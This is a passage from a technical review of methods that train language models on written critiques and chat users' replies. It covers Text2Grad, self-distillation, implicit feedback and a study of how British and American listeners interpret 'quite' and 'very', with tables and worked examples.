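| PPO | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
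| Training on rewrites | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| *Text2Grad* | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |
| *Text2Grad*, phrases marked without a prior critique | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |

Without the written reasoning, the method performed worse than PPO on programming and open questions, so marking phrases alone is not enough. The smaller model is also unreliable at finding faults in ordinary prose. On open questions, it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as poor, and only 46% of the tokens it marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o.

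Some criticism is about what a text leaves out, so it can't be attached to a phrase. In the example *Text2Grad* uses to explain its method, GPT-4o criticises a summary for omitting a character's worry about having a manuscript rejected. The list of poor phrases contains "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Penalising those phrases may make room for the missing point, but it doesn't show the model what to add.

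GPT-4o wrote the critiques in all the main experiments. One further test used human feedback on the 5,000 summaries that Scheurer and colleagues had collected. With this feedback, the model's summaries scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which measures resemblance to a reference summary, compared with 0.291 with GPT-4o's critiques. The close scores are encouraging, but the annotators had to name one shortcoming each, and resemblance to a reference is weak evidence that the model learned what they cared about.

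*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to web applications. A language model traces each failure to the code that probably caused it, and training gives that code three times the usual weight when the application scores below average. People contribute only the rubrics that define success, which a language model also helps write.

### Learning from the second attempt

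In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that turning text into scores for phrases reduces it to the same kind of numerical signal as before. They instead give the model the written critique and let it revise its answer. However, critiques are available during training but usually not when the model is in use. When the researchers simply rewarded good answers on both attempts, the model got better at using critiques, but its first answers hardly improved.

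They tried two remedies. One trains the model to give its revised answer straight away, without the critique. Each revised answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts at a puzzle are right, and all eight are right after a critique. Each revised answer then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the average reward of the revised answers were subtracted instead, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

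The other remedy trains the model to predict the critique c of its answer y to a question x, by minimising

−log P(c | x, y)

in addition to the usual reinforcement learning. Afterwards the model can also write critiques of its own answers and use them to revise.

The table gives scores for first answers, without any critique. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. The two writing tests use a scale from 1 to 10.

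| Test | Reward only | Both attempts rewarded | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (%) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH500, competition maths (%) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench, stories | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Learning from revisions worked less well when the critique indicated only whether the first answer was correct, so the critique's content matters as well as the chance to revise.

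Qwen3-235B, a large language model, wrote all of this feedback. A separate checker or judge scores every answer, so the critiques don't define the goal. They help the model earn a reward that already exists, as the instructions did in Montezuma's Revenge. The same is true of *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its system shows the model several of its failed attempts together with the critiques, so that the model can combine the usable parts. On open-ended tasks, Qwen3-235B supplied both the critiques and the scores.

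### The critic as a perfect witness

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH come closest to filling the gap Casper and colleagues described, because they use human critiques to train reward models for language models. But neither tries to solve the inverse problem. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe an ideal reward as a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy and politeness, with different weights for each pair of answers. They expect a good critique to identify the qualities and weights that decided the choice. A system that learns to reproduce human critiques therefore takes them at face value, like the literal listener in the cookie example, because it has no model of how someone with given preferences would choose her words.

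This would be reasonable if critiques were complete, sincere and clear. In the last row of the overlap table, the human's critique is incomplete and gives only one reason. The model gives that reason and two others, and it loses the bonus even if all three are true and decisive. EnGRICH does not penalize extra points. But if critics seldom mention an answer's tone, the rubric writer will tend to leave tone out, and the reward model will get no credit for assessing it.

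People don't always give their real reasons. Suppose an annotator rejects an answer because she finds it condescending, but writes that the other one "has a bit more detail". A model that calls the rejected answer condescending has identified her real reason but gets no bonus, while one that praises the extra detail does. A wrong choice still can't score higher than a correct one, because a correct choice gets at least 1 whatever reasons come with it and a wrong choice never gets more than 0. But MetaRM may learn from such critiques to reward mentions of detail, then do so on the roughly 128,000 pairs that have no human critique to correct it.

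The training data probably contain little of this kind of politeness. Annotators who compare two anonymous machine-written answers have no author's feelings to protect, and Scheurer and colleagues asked their annotators directly for the worst fault. A person talking to an assistant she uses every day may be less frank.

Two methods use a separate language model to interpret unclear comments. One uses GPT-5 mini to determine whether "flows better" and "is well organised" are the same argument, and the other uses Qwen3.7-Max to identify the points in a vague comment. Neither records how uncertain these interpretations are. Scheurer and colleagues' selection program failed once many people wrote the comments, which shows why recording that uncertainty matters.

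None of these papers models a critic's imprecision or background. Song and colleagues come closest with their critique predictor, which estimates how likely a critic is to use particular words in a given situation. Unlike a speaker model, it leaves out the critic's preferences. If it were trained on a polite critic's feedback, it would learn to predict polite remarks but not the preferences behind them. This problem did not come up in the study because all the feedback came from one language model following the researchers' instructions.

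Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer to populations with different regional or cultural preferences. This is a practical problem for MetaRM, because its input includes no information about the critic. Suppose that 80% of critics reject a kind of answer for being too blunt, and 20% for being too vague. A model that minimises squared error learns the average, so with λ at 1 it would give a bonus of about 0.8 for "too blunt" and 0.2 for "too vague". The reward model would learn to give the majority's reason to everyone, including the people who had rejected the answer for being vague.

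## Users' replies in chat as a training signal

Annotators write critiques on request, whereas users of a chat assistant just type their next message, which may be about the last answer or about something else. These messages cost developers nothing to collect and come from people with real needs, but a system that learns from them must first identify which ones are feedback.

### What people type next

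Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The messages after the opening requests divide as follows.

| Type of follow-up | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New request | A poem about AI, after an opening "hi" | 55% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | "give me 20 more make them creative" | 36% |
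| Another attempt, without feedback | The same request with "Best" added | 7% |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you" | 2% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback, presumably because satisfied users had already left.

Some replies are hard to categorize. One user asked what wearing a hood means in a particular world, then asked how its different social classes see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback on the first answer, but the user might equally have asked it because a good answer made them curious. Another user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and later complained "i said 2000 + word", which misquotes the request but is a better guide to what the user wanted.

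Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled conversations by hand and found feedback far more often, in 30 of the 34 second messages they read from WildChat. They agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Across whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

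### Rewriting answers in light of the reply

Jin and colleagues train a model on users' replies that contain feedback. The model rewrites its earlier answer to address the reply, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. They use a pair only if a reward model scores the rewrite above the original and the pair passes further quality checks.

For requests that drew no reply, a language model reads the user's past messages and writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. The model being trained writes 64 answers to the request, and an existing reward model scores each one given the persona. Training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The persona is in effect an estimate of the weights w, written in words and based on many utterances, but without a measure of uncertainty.

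The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. To avoid training it on ChatGPT's writing, they kept the users' messages and had Llama regenerate the assistant's side of each conversation. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer may therefore follow a Llama answer without that fault.

The main test used held-out conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and the table shows how often o3 preferred the model's.

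| Training | Fits the persona (%) | Follows the request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites that ignore the reply | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites that use the reply | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Training on rewrites raised the overall score by 13.8 points even when the model wasn't given the reply, and including the reply added another 5.7. The persona added 8.3 points to the score for fit and 3.4 to the overall score. On AlpacaEval, a standard test with no user history, the reply added 7.5 points and the persona 10.1, but correcting for answer length reduced both gains to less than a point. Ten people who compared answers preferred the two trained models to the untrained Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but that comparison doesn't isolate the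 effect of the replies.

The quality checks mattered most. Without them, the gain from rewriting fell from more than 20 points to 2.5 on the held-out conversations. Much of the apparent learning from users therefore depends on an existing reward model. That model filters out bad advice, but it can also discard a sensible correction from someone with unusual tastes.

### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

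*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a language model can often identify what was wrong with its answer when given the user's reply. Its method omits the sorting, the rewrites and the reward model.

The model receives the conversation again, this time with the user's next message added and an instruction to use it as guidance. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. If x is the conversation before the answer, y the answer and u the reply, the training signal for token i is

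A_i = ln P(y_i | x, u, earlier tokens) − ln P(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. This method is called self-distillation because the teacher is the same model with the user's reply in its input.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns show what might happen if the user had asked for 27 × 4 instead.

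| Token | Before the reply | After the objection | Signal | After "27 × 4" | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have stopped there. "Water" is penalized little because it is still a reasonable next word after the comma. The model itself assigns credit by interpreting the user's reply, and assigning credit was the hard part of learning from praise in the object-collecting game.

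The last column reflects plots that Kleine Buening and colleagues made of the signal in illustrative conversations. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, the signal was close to zero, apart from some weakly positive values on tokens the model had been unsure about. This is why the method can skip the sorting step. The plots cover only a small set of examples, so they don't show how much stray signal would build up over thousands of changes of subject.

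*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the technique and mostly applied it to feedback such as error messages from code. On competitive programming problems, the technique reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a strong method that learns from scores alone. The advantage grew with model size, as one would expect if the teacher has to understand the feedback.

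For chat, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. These gave them about 50,000 replies. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | Open questions (AlpacaEval) | Explicit instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
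| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained on examples | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unselected conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

Apart from one large jump, the gains are small but fairly consistent. They don't come from copying the answers in the data, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

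The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, simple summaries, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 replies and more than 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. However, the user was played by another language model, which was told to use "straightforward language" and to comment only on its assigned preferences. It gave feedback like the direct speaker in the kitchen example, and the experiment did not include a user who spoke like the pleasant one.

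### In what sense the model infers a reward

No reward function appears anywhere in self-distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the signal nevertheless tracks one, given two assumptions that they call idealised. The user picks a reply by a version of Jeon and colleagues' noisy choice:

P(u | x, y) = P(u | x) × exp(r(x, y, u)) / Z(x, y)

where r is her reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. And the model that has seen the reply updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

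P(y | x, u) = P(y | x) × P(u | x, y) / P(u | x)

Put together, these give the signal for a whole answer:

ln (P(y | x, u) / P(y | x)) = r(x, y, u) − ln Z(x, y)

Averaged over the replies the user might send, the right-hand side is the reward of the answer minus ln Z. But Z also depends on the answer. If the user values one answer 5 points more than another, whatever she says next, then r and ln Z are both 5 higher for the better answer, and the signal is the same for both answers.

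The Bayesian assumption also predicts a change in the wrong direction when a user complains. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "YES" or "YES, water is wet", and the objection follows the short answer 1% of the time and the long one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the objection raises the probability of the long answer from 0.5 to 0.97. In the paper's own example, however, the signal penalises the extra words. This is likely because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance for its answer rather than to guess which answer provoked it.

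A better description is that the model infers what someone who would send this reply wanted, then evaluates its earlier answer against that inference. This is reward inference from language, but the speaker model is implicit in the network, so nobody can inspect or correct it. If someone thanks the assistant for a poor answer out of politeness, the signal will be right only if the model recognizes that the thanks were merely polite.

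### Are replies too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues are much less optimistic. They took requests that had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once with the complaint and once without it. On WildChat, a reward model rated the answer written with the complaint higher only 9% of the time, or 44% when the reward model was also given the complaint. On LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people try out and compare models, the figures were 19% and 48%.

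They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 such answers. These are the results with WildChat data.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew a complaint, ignoring it | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

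Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, where requests from real users average about 500 tokens. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that long requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may then follow what the request says less closely.

Praise can also be a misleading training signal. In both collections, the prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation can't distinguish these users from well-meaning ones.

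Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that judges can miss the improvements feedback brings when they don't see the user's complaint. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, and a stronger model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. On real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, a judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint picked the fixed one just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

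The figures from real conversations are weak evidence. Checking whether a revision addresses the user's complaint favours the revision written with that complaint in view, and human checkers barely agreed with the judge model's verdicts (a kappa of 0.24). A controlled test gives stronger evidence, because the researchers planted errors in good answers and so knew what a correct revision looked like. Agreement with the human checks was high in this test (0.81). Feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen, though the judge model still missed many of Gemini's corrections.

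The judges' not seeing the user's complaint can't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, since their reward model didn't prefer the answers that used the complaint even when the complaint was in its input. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models. The two studies are compatible if replies are strong evidence of what one person wanted from one answer but much weaker evidence of what a model should do in general. The large effect of Jin and colleagues' quality checks fits that interpretation.

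Even vague feedback helped. In a smaller version of the controlled test, Qwen fixed 49% of the planted errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told only what the problem was, and 81% when the feedback explained the correction.

### One email or every answer

Even a clear, sincere reply doesn't show how widely it applies. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The request may reflect that person's diet or only that of tonight's guests, but it shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of cases that way, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments.

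The same difficulty arises within one person's requests. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that applies this comment too broadly will also drop emojis from messages to friends. Their method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to write one set of requests to which the comment applies and another set that look similar but to which it doesn't. A third set comes from an unrelated dataset. The model revises its answers to the first set to follow the comment, and is trained to favour the revisions. On the other two sets, it is trained to keep its original answers.

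They tried this on Mistral-7B with 100 comments. Both columns below measure how far behaviour moved in the direction of the comment, with 1 as the maximum.

| Method | Where the comment applies (higher is better) | Where it doesn't (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment included in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training on the revised answers alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
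| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Training with C3PO makes a model somewhat less likely to follow a comment where it applies, but much less likely to follow it where it doesn't. However, the method relies on GPT-4 to determine where each comment applies, and the researchers chose comments meant for limited situations. Chat users who write only "too casual" leave out phrases like "to my boss" that would show where the comment applies.

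Later work has mostly addressed whose preference a comment expresses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discard feedback that doesn't hold for everyone, and Jin and colleagues attach it to a persona. But a persona has at most five points, which leaves little room for the situation, and Jin and colleagues found users who want step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation sets no explicit limit on where a comment applies. When a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, the signal penalises "Hey" and "Just". They expect the model to write more formally when this user needs help with work emails, but the training includes nothing like C3PO's protected requests to keep other emails from changing.

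### People who leave without complaining

All of these methods learn most from users who stay in the conversation and object to an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations because the user never replied to the answer. Jin and colleagues kept only users with at least three conversations and some meaningful feedback. They note that satisfied users often end the conversation without comment, but users who have given up do the same.

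Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this problem for actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act. Silence can therefore mean that she disliked the answer, that she wasn't inclined to act, or both. Their method trains one model to predict liking and another to predict the inclination to act, and uses both to interpret silence.

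Suppose people like 70% of answers. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, an uncopied one still has a 32% chance of being liked:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32

If they copy only 20% of the casual conversation they like, the chance is 65%. Treating silence as dislike in both cases would teach the model to avoid casual conversation.

On three datasets with simulated copying, the method predicted the original ratings better than a reward model that treated silence as dislike. On one, it explained 79% of the variation, compared with the reward model's 55%. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of liking and inclination are correct, which the data alone can't guarantee. Users who copy 14% of some kind of answer may like 70% and copy a fifth of those, or like 20% and copy most of those. Wang and colleagues also assume that any reaction means approval,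 which would not hold for a polite "thanks".

People who complain indirectly are even harder to detect than those who leave no message, because their messages can look positive. Someone who gets a useless answer may write "Thanks, I'll have a think" and move on to another question. Jin and colleagues' classifier would probably classify this as praise, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues remove positive feedback before they begin. In self-distillation, the change of subject would produce almost no signal, and the thanks might even reinforce the answer. Both teams also excluded conversations in languages other than English, which leaves out many speakers who consider indirect refusal ordinary good manners.

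## How British and American listeners interpret "quite" and "very"

Cultural differences remain in English-only data because English speakers interpret some words differently. The VADER word list used in the object-collecting game gives "quite" and "very" equal strength, which is closer to American usage than to British.

The linguist Lynne Murphy's blog post *quite* (2008) describes a leaflet she received in Brighton. In it, a parliamentary candidate asked residents how concerned they were about changes affecting a local hospital, with the answers "very", "quite" and "not at all". British readers would take "quite" as the middle option, but Americans would see two strong answers and no moderate one. A developer who put the same three options under a chatbot's answers would get ratings that mean different things in the two countries.

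British and American listeners may interpret a word like "quite" differently because it has a different meaning in each country. Or the word may mean the same in both, but people follow different norms about softening what they say, and listeners allow for this. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*.

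### Three versions of the same scenes

In their first experiment, 49 participants, 23 from the UK and 26 from the US, read short scenes that ended with a remark. In one scene, Amy has asked a friend for tips on baking bread and says, "Thank you for those tips. You've been very helpful." Participants moved a slider between "minimally helpful" and "maximally helpful" to show how helpful they thought Amy had found the tips.

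The scenes combined five modifiers (slightly, kind of, quite, very, extremely) with seven adjectives (exhausted, boring, difficult, concerned, understandable, impressive, helpful). Each participant rated 35 remarks with a modifier and 35 without. Because people use sliders differently, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that everyone's had the same average and spread. They then subtracted the rating of the plain remark from the rating of the modified one to isolate the modifier's effect.

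British participants interpreted "quite" as weaker than Americans did (β = −0.28, p = .023) and "very" as stronger (β = 0.28, p = .032). Both gaps are measured in standard deviations of one person's ratings. The other three modifiers showed no reliable difference, and both groups ranked all five in the same order, from "slightly" up to "extremely". The gap for "quite" appeared only with negative adjectives such as "boring" (p = .022), while the gap for "very" was largest with positive ones (p = .053).

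In the second experiment, 39 participants (19 British, 20 American) read the same scenes, but a narrator's description replaced the conversation, as in "The tips are very helpful, and Amy thanks Lisa for it." A narrator has no reason to spare anyone's feelings, so any remaining difference between British and American readers probably comes from the meaning of the word. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the one for "quite" remained. "Quite" weakened adjectives for British readers and, if anything, strengthened them for Americans.

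If politeness had been weakening the modifiers' effect in conversation, they should have had a stronger effect in narration. Their effect was instead weaker in narration, though not significantly (p = .13). Machino and colleagues suggest that this is because adding a word takes a speaker effort, so when Amy says "very", her listener assumes that she had a reason, while a narrator's "very" doesn't prompt the same assumption.

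In the third experiment, 40 participants from the two countries rated how polite Amy was in the original scenes. They considered it impolite to tone down something positive, as in "slightly helpful". These ratings helped to predict how people had interpreted the remarks in the first experiment, so politeness affects interpretation. But once the statistical model accounted for the combination of modifier and adjective, adding each country's politeness ratings made no significant difference (p = .60). British and American ideas of politeness, as measured here, did not explain why the two groups interpreted "quite" differently.

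### How solid is the difference?

The samples are small, and the p-values for the individual words are not far below .05. Machino and colleagues compared five modifiers, and a strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below .01, which neither "quite" nor "very" meets. The overall test of whether the modifiers differ between the countries is more convincing (p = .006). The disappearance of the "very" gap in narration is weak evidence, since a study with about 20 people per country could easily miss a gap of that size.

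Other evidence makes it more believable that British and American listeners interpret "quite" differently, but not that the difference is limited to negative words. *How being ‘quite wrong’ can have a different meaning to Americans* describes how Trudgill's American girlfriend called his father's paintings "quite nice". She meant it as a compliment, but his father took it as faint praise. According to Trudgill, the weaker sense of "quite" appeared in Britain only in the 19th century and never really developed in America. The experiment included only three positive adjectives, so it may have missed a difference for positive words.

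In *Geographic variation of quite + ADJ in twenty national varieties of English*, Levshina (2014) analysed almost 240,000 uses of "quite" before an adjective on web pages. She also searched for phrases such as "quite or very good", which make sense only if the two words differ in strength. These phrases were most common in Britain and rare in the US.

But with adjectives that are already extreme, British "quite" means "completely", so "quite awful" is worse than "awful". This complicates the experiment, because Machino and colleagues grouped "exhausted", which is arguably such an adjective, with "boring" and "difficult". It also means that no single adjustment to "quite" would suit all British criticism.

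A YouGov survey gives the experiment mild support, although one result seems to contradict it. People in both countries scored words from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and Quartz reported that "quite bad" scored about the same in each. But "very bad" scored 1.76 in Britain, according to *How good is "good"?* (Smith, 2018), and 2.22 in the US, according to YouGov's American report. The drop from "quite bad" to "very bad" is therefore about half a point larger in Britain, as one would expect if "quite" has a weaker effect there and "very" a stronger one. The support is only mild because Britons also gave lower scores to words with no modifier, such as "abysmal", which scored 1.21 in Britain and 2.55 in the US. Machino and colleagues used rescaling and subtraction to try to remove this kind of general difference.

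### A speaker who also wants to be kind

The experiments alone can't show how meaning, politeness and effort combine, so Machino and colleagues fitted a model of the speaker. They adapted it from *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020), which extends the Rational Speech Acts model to people who don't want to hurt each other's feelings.

In Yoon and colleagues' main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. She thinks it deserves somewhere between zero and three hearts. She can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or put "not" in front of any of these. Her choice depends on three aims and a cost:

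- She wants Bob to learn her real opinion.
- She wants him to feel good, so she gains from phrases that make him think the poem deserves more hearts.
- She wants to come across as a certain kind of person, such as one who is both honest and kind.
- Longer phrases take more effort.

A speaker asked about a bad poem could call it "terrible" to be honest or "amazing" to be kind. In the model, a speaker who also wants to appear both honest and kind prefers something indirect, like "not terrible". The full model, which includes all three aims, predicted people's choices better than versions with only some of them.

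Bob has to infer how good the poem was from what Ann said. "Amazing" could mean that the poem was good or that Ann was being nice, but "terrible" is easy to interpret because nobody says it to be nice. The kitchen robot faces the same ambiguity when its pleasant owner praises it. Yoon and colleagues model a listener who infers the speaker's kindness and the quality of the poem together. They assume that listeners start with no particular expectation about kindness, but note that this expectation plausibly varies by culture.

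Machino and colleagues dropped the third aim. In their version, a speaker who found something boring to degree s values an utterance u at

U(u | s) = φ_i × ln P_literal(s | u) + φ_s × K(u) − C(u)

The first term is informativeness, or how strongly the words would lead a literal listener to the right degree. K(u) is the kindness of the words, taken from the politeness ratings in the third experiment. C(u) is the penalty for adding a modifier. The weights φ_i and φ_s represent how much the speaker cares about being informative and kind, respectively.

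For the literal listener, each modifier has a lower and an upper threshold, and the phrase fits any degree between them. The speaker picks phrases with probability

P(u | s) ∝ exp(U(u | s))

and the listener inverts this with Bayes' rule:

P(s | u) ∝ P(u | s) × P(s)

Kindness and cost depend on the phrase, not on how boring the thing was, so they can change the interpretation only by changing how the phrase compares with the others the speaker might have used. The weight on kindness is also fixed and known to the listener, so unlike Bob, this listener never considers whether a particular speaker is just being nice.

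### What differs between the two countries

Machino and colleagues fitted nine versions of the model to the ratings from the first experiment. Each version let different parts of the model vary between Britain and the US. The table gives two standard scores, AIC and BIC, for which lower is better. Both fall as the fit improves and rise with each extra parameter, by 2 points for AIC and about 8 for BIC here.

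| What may differ between the countries | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on informativeness | 16 | 22,520 | 22,618 |
| Cost of a modifier | 16 | 22,529 | 22,627 |
| Cost and informativeness | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
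| Meanings of all the words | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Giving each country its own weight on kindness did not improve the fit, so both scores got worse. Both scores improved considerably when each country had its own meaning of "quite". This model also did better than one with separate weights for cost and informativeness, which has the same number of parameters.

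The best version depends on the score used. Letting everything differ is best by AIC, and on that basis Machino and colleagues conclude that meanings and speaking norms both matter. By BIC, the best version lets only "quite" differ, and letting everything differ is even worse than assuming no cultural difference. None of the nine versions let only "quite", cost and informativeness vary, which would be an obvious compromise.

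Both scores probably overstate the evidence. The BIC penalty corresponds to a sample of about 3,430, which is 49 people times 70 ratings. If one participant has an unusual idea of "quite", the calculation counts their seven unusual ratings as separate pieces of evidence. The version in which only "very" differs also scores within four points of the version in which only "quite" differs, so the comparison is better evidence that some meaning differs than that the meaning of "quite" does.

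The kindness term contributed little to the model, since setting its weight to zero hardly worsened the fit for either country. The results therefore don't show that Britons and Americans are equally polite. Machino and colleagues suspect that their politeness ratings also picked up sarcasm and exaggeration, and that using one weight per country hides differences within each country. Unlike theirs, the politeness model in *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* accounts for the influence of what other people in the community usually say.

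British and American conventions differ more clearly for whole phrases than for single modifiers. *British subtext* (Smith, 2019) reports a light-hearted YouGov survey, based on an internet joke, in which 68% of Britons thought that someone who says "with the greatest respect" is calling you an idiot. Only 40% of Americans agreed, and 49% took it to mean "I am listening to you". Similarly, 48% of Britons but only 32% of Americans took "I hear what you say" as a refusal to discuss the matter further. A system that received either phrase as feedback could not interpret it using thresholds for "quite" and "very".

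### One remark, two penalties

Suppose a user tells a chat assistant "that answer was quite boring", and the assistant has to turn this into a penalty between 1 (hardly boring) and 5 (extremely boring). Machino and colleagues do not report their fitted thresholds, so the ones below are invented and exaggerate the difference to make it visible.

| Phrase | Degrees it fits in Britain | Degrees it fits in the US |
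|---|---|---|
| "boring" | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| "quite boring" | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| "very boring" | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

Let all five degrees be equally likely beforehand, set the weight on informativeness to 1 and ignore kindness. Give each modifier a cost of 0.69, which halves its score. Now take an answer that is boring to degree 3. In Britain, plain "boring" scores 0.2, because a literal listener would spread his belief over five degrees. "Quite boring" scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The British speaker therefore says "quite boring" with probability

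0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2) ≈ 0.56

For an American, "quite boring" covers three degrees, so it scores 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17 and has a probability of 0.45. If the answer is of degree 4 or 5, the American could also say "very boring", which lowers the probability of "quite boring" to 0.27. Inverting these probabilities gives the following beliefs about the answer.

| Degree | British speaker | American speaker |
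|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Average penalty | 2.5 | 3.8 |

If the user had said only "boring", the penalties would have been 2.6 and 2.4. So in this example, "quite" slightly softens the British complaint and greatly strengthens the American one.

A system that ignores the difference and averages the two penalties gets 3.2, which is about 0.7 too harsh for the British user and 0.7 too lenient for the American. The average can also lead to the wrong choice. If another answer is known to deserve a penalty of 3, the British user would prefer the "quite boring" answer and the American would prefer the other, but the system would choose the other for both.

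The system could treat the user's dialect as unknown and infer it along with the penalty, as the listener in the mushroom game inferred the speaker's horizon. But the two groups here use "quite boring" almost equally often, so hearing it raises the probability that the user is British only from 0.5 to 0.53. The system would need other evidence, such as which answers the user later chooses. Even the user's nationality would be only a rough guide, because people vary within each country. For this reason, Machino and colleagues recommend a hierarchical model that represents variation within cultures as well as between them.

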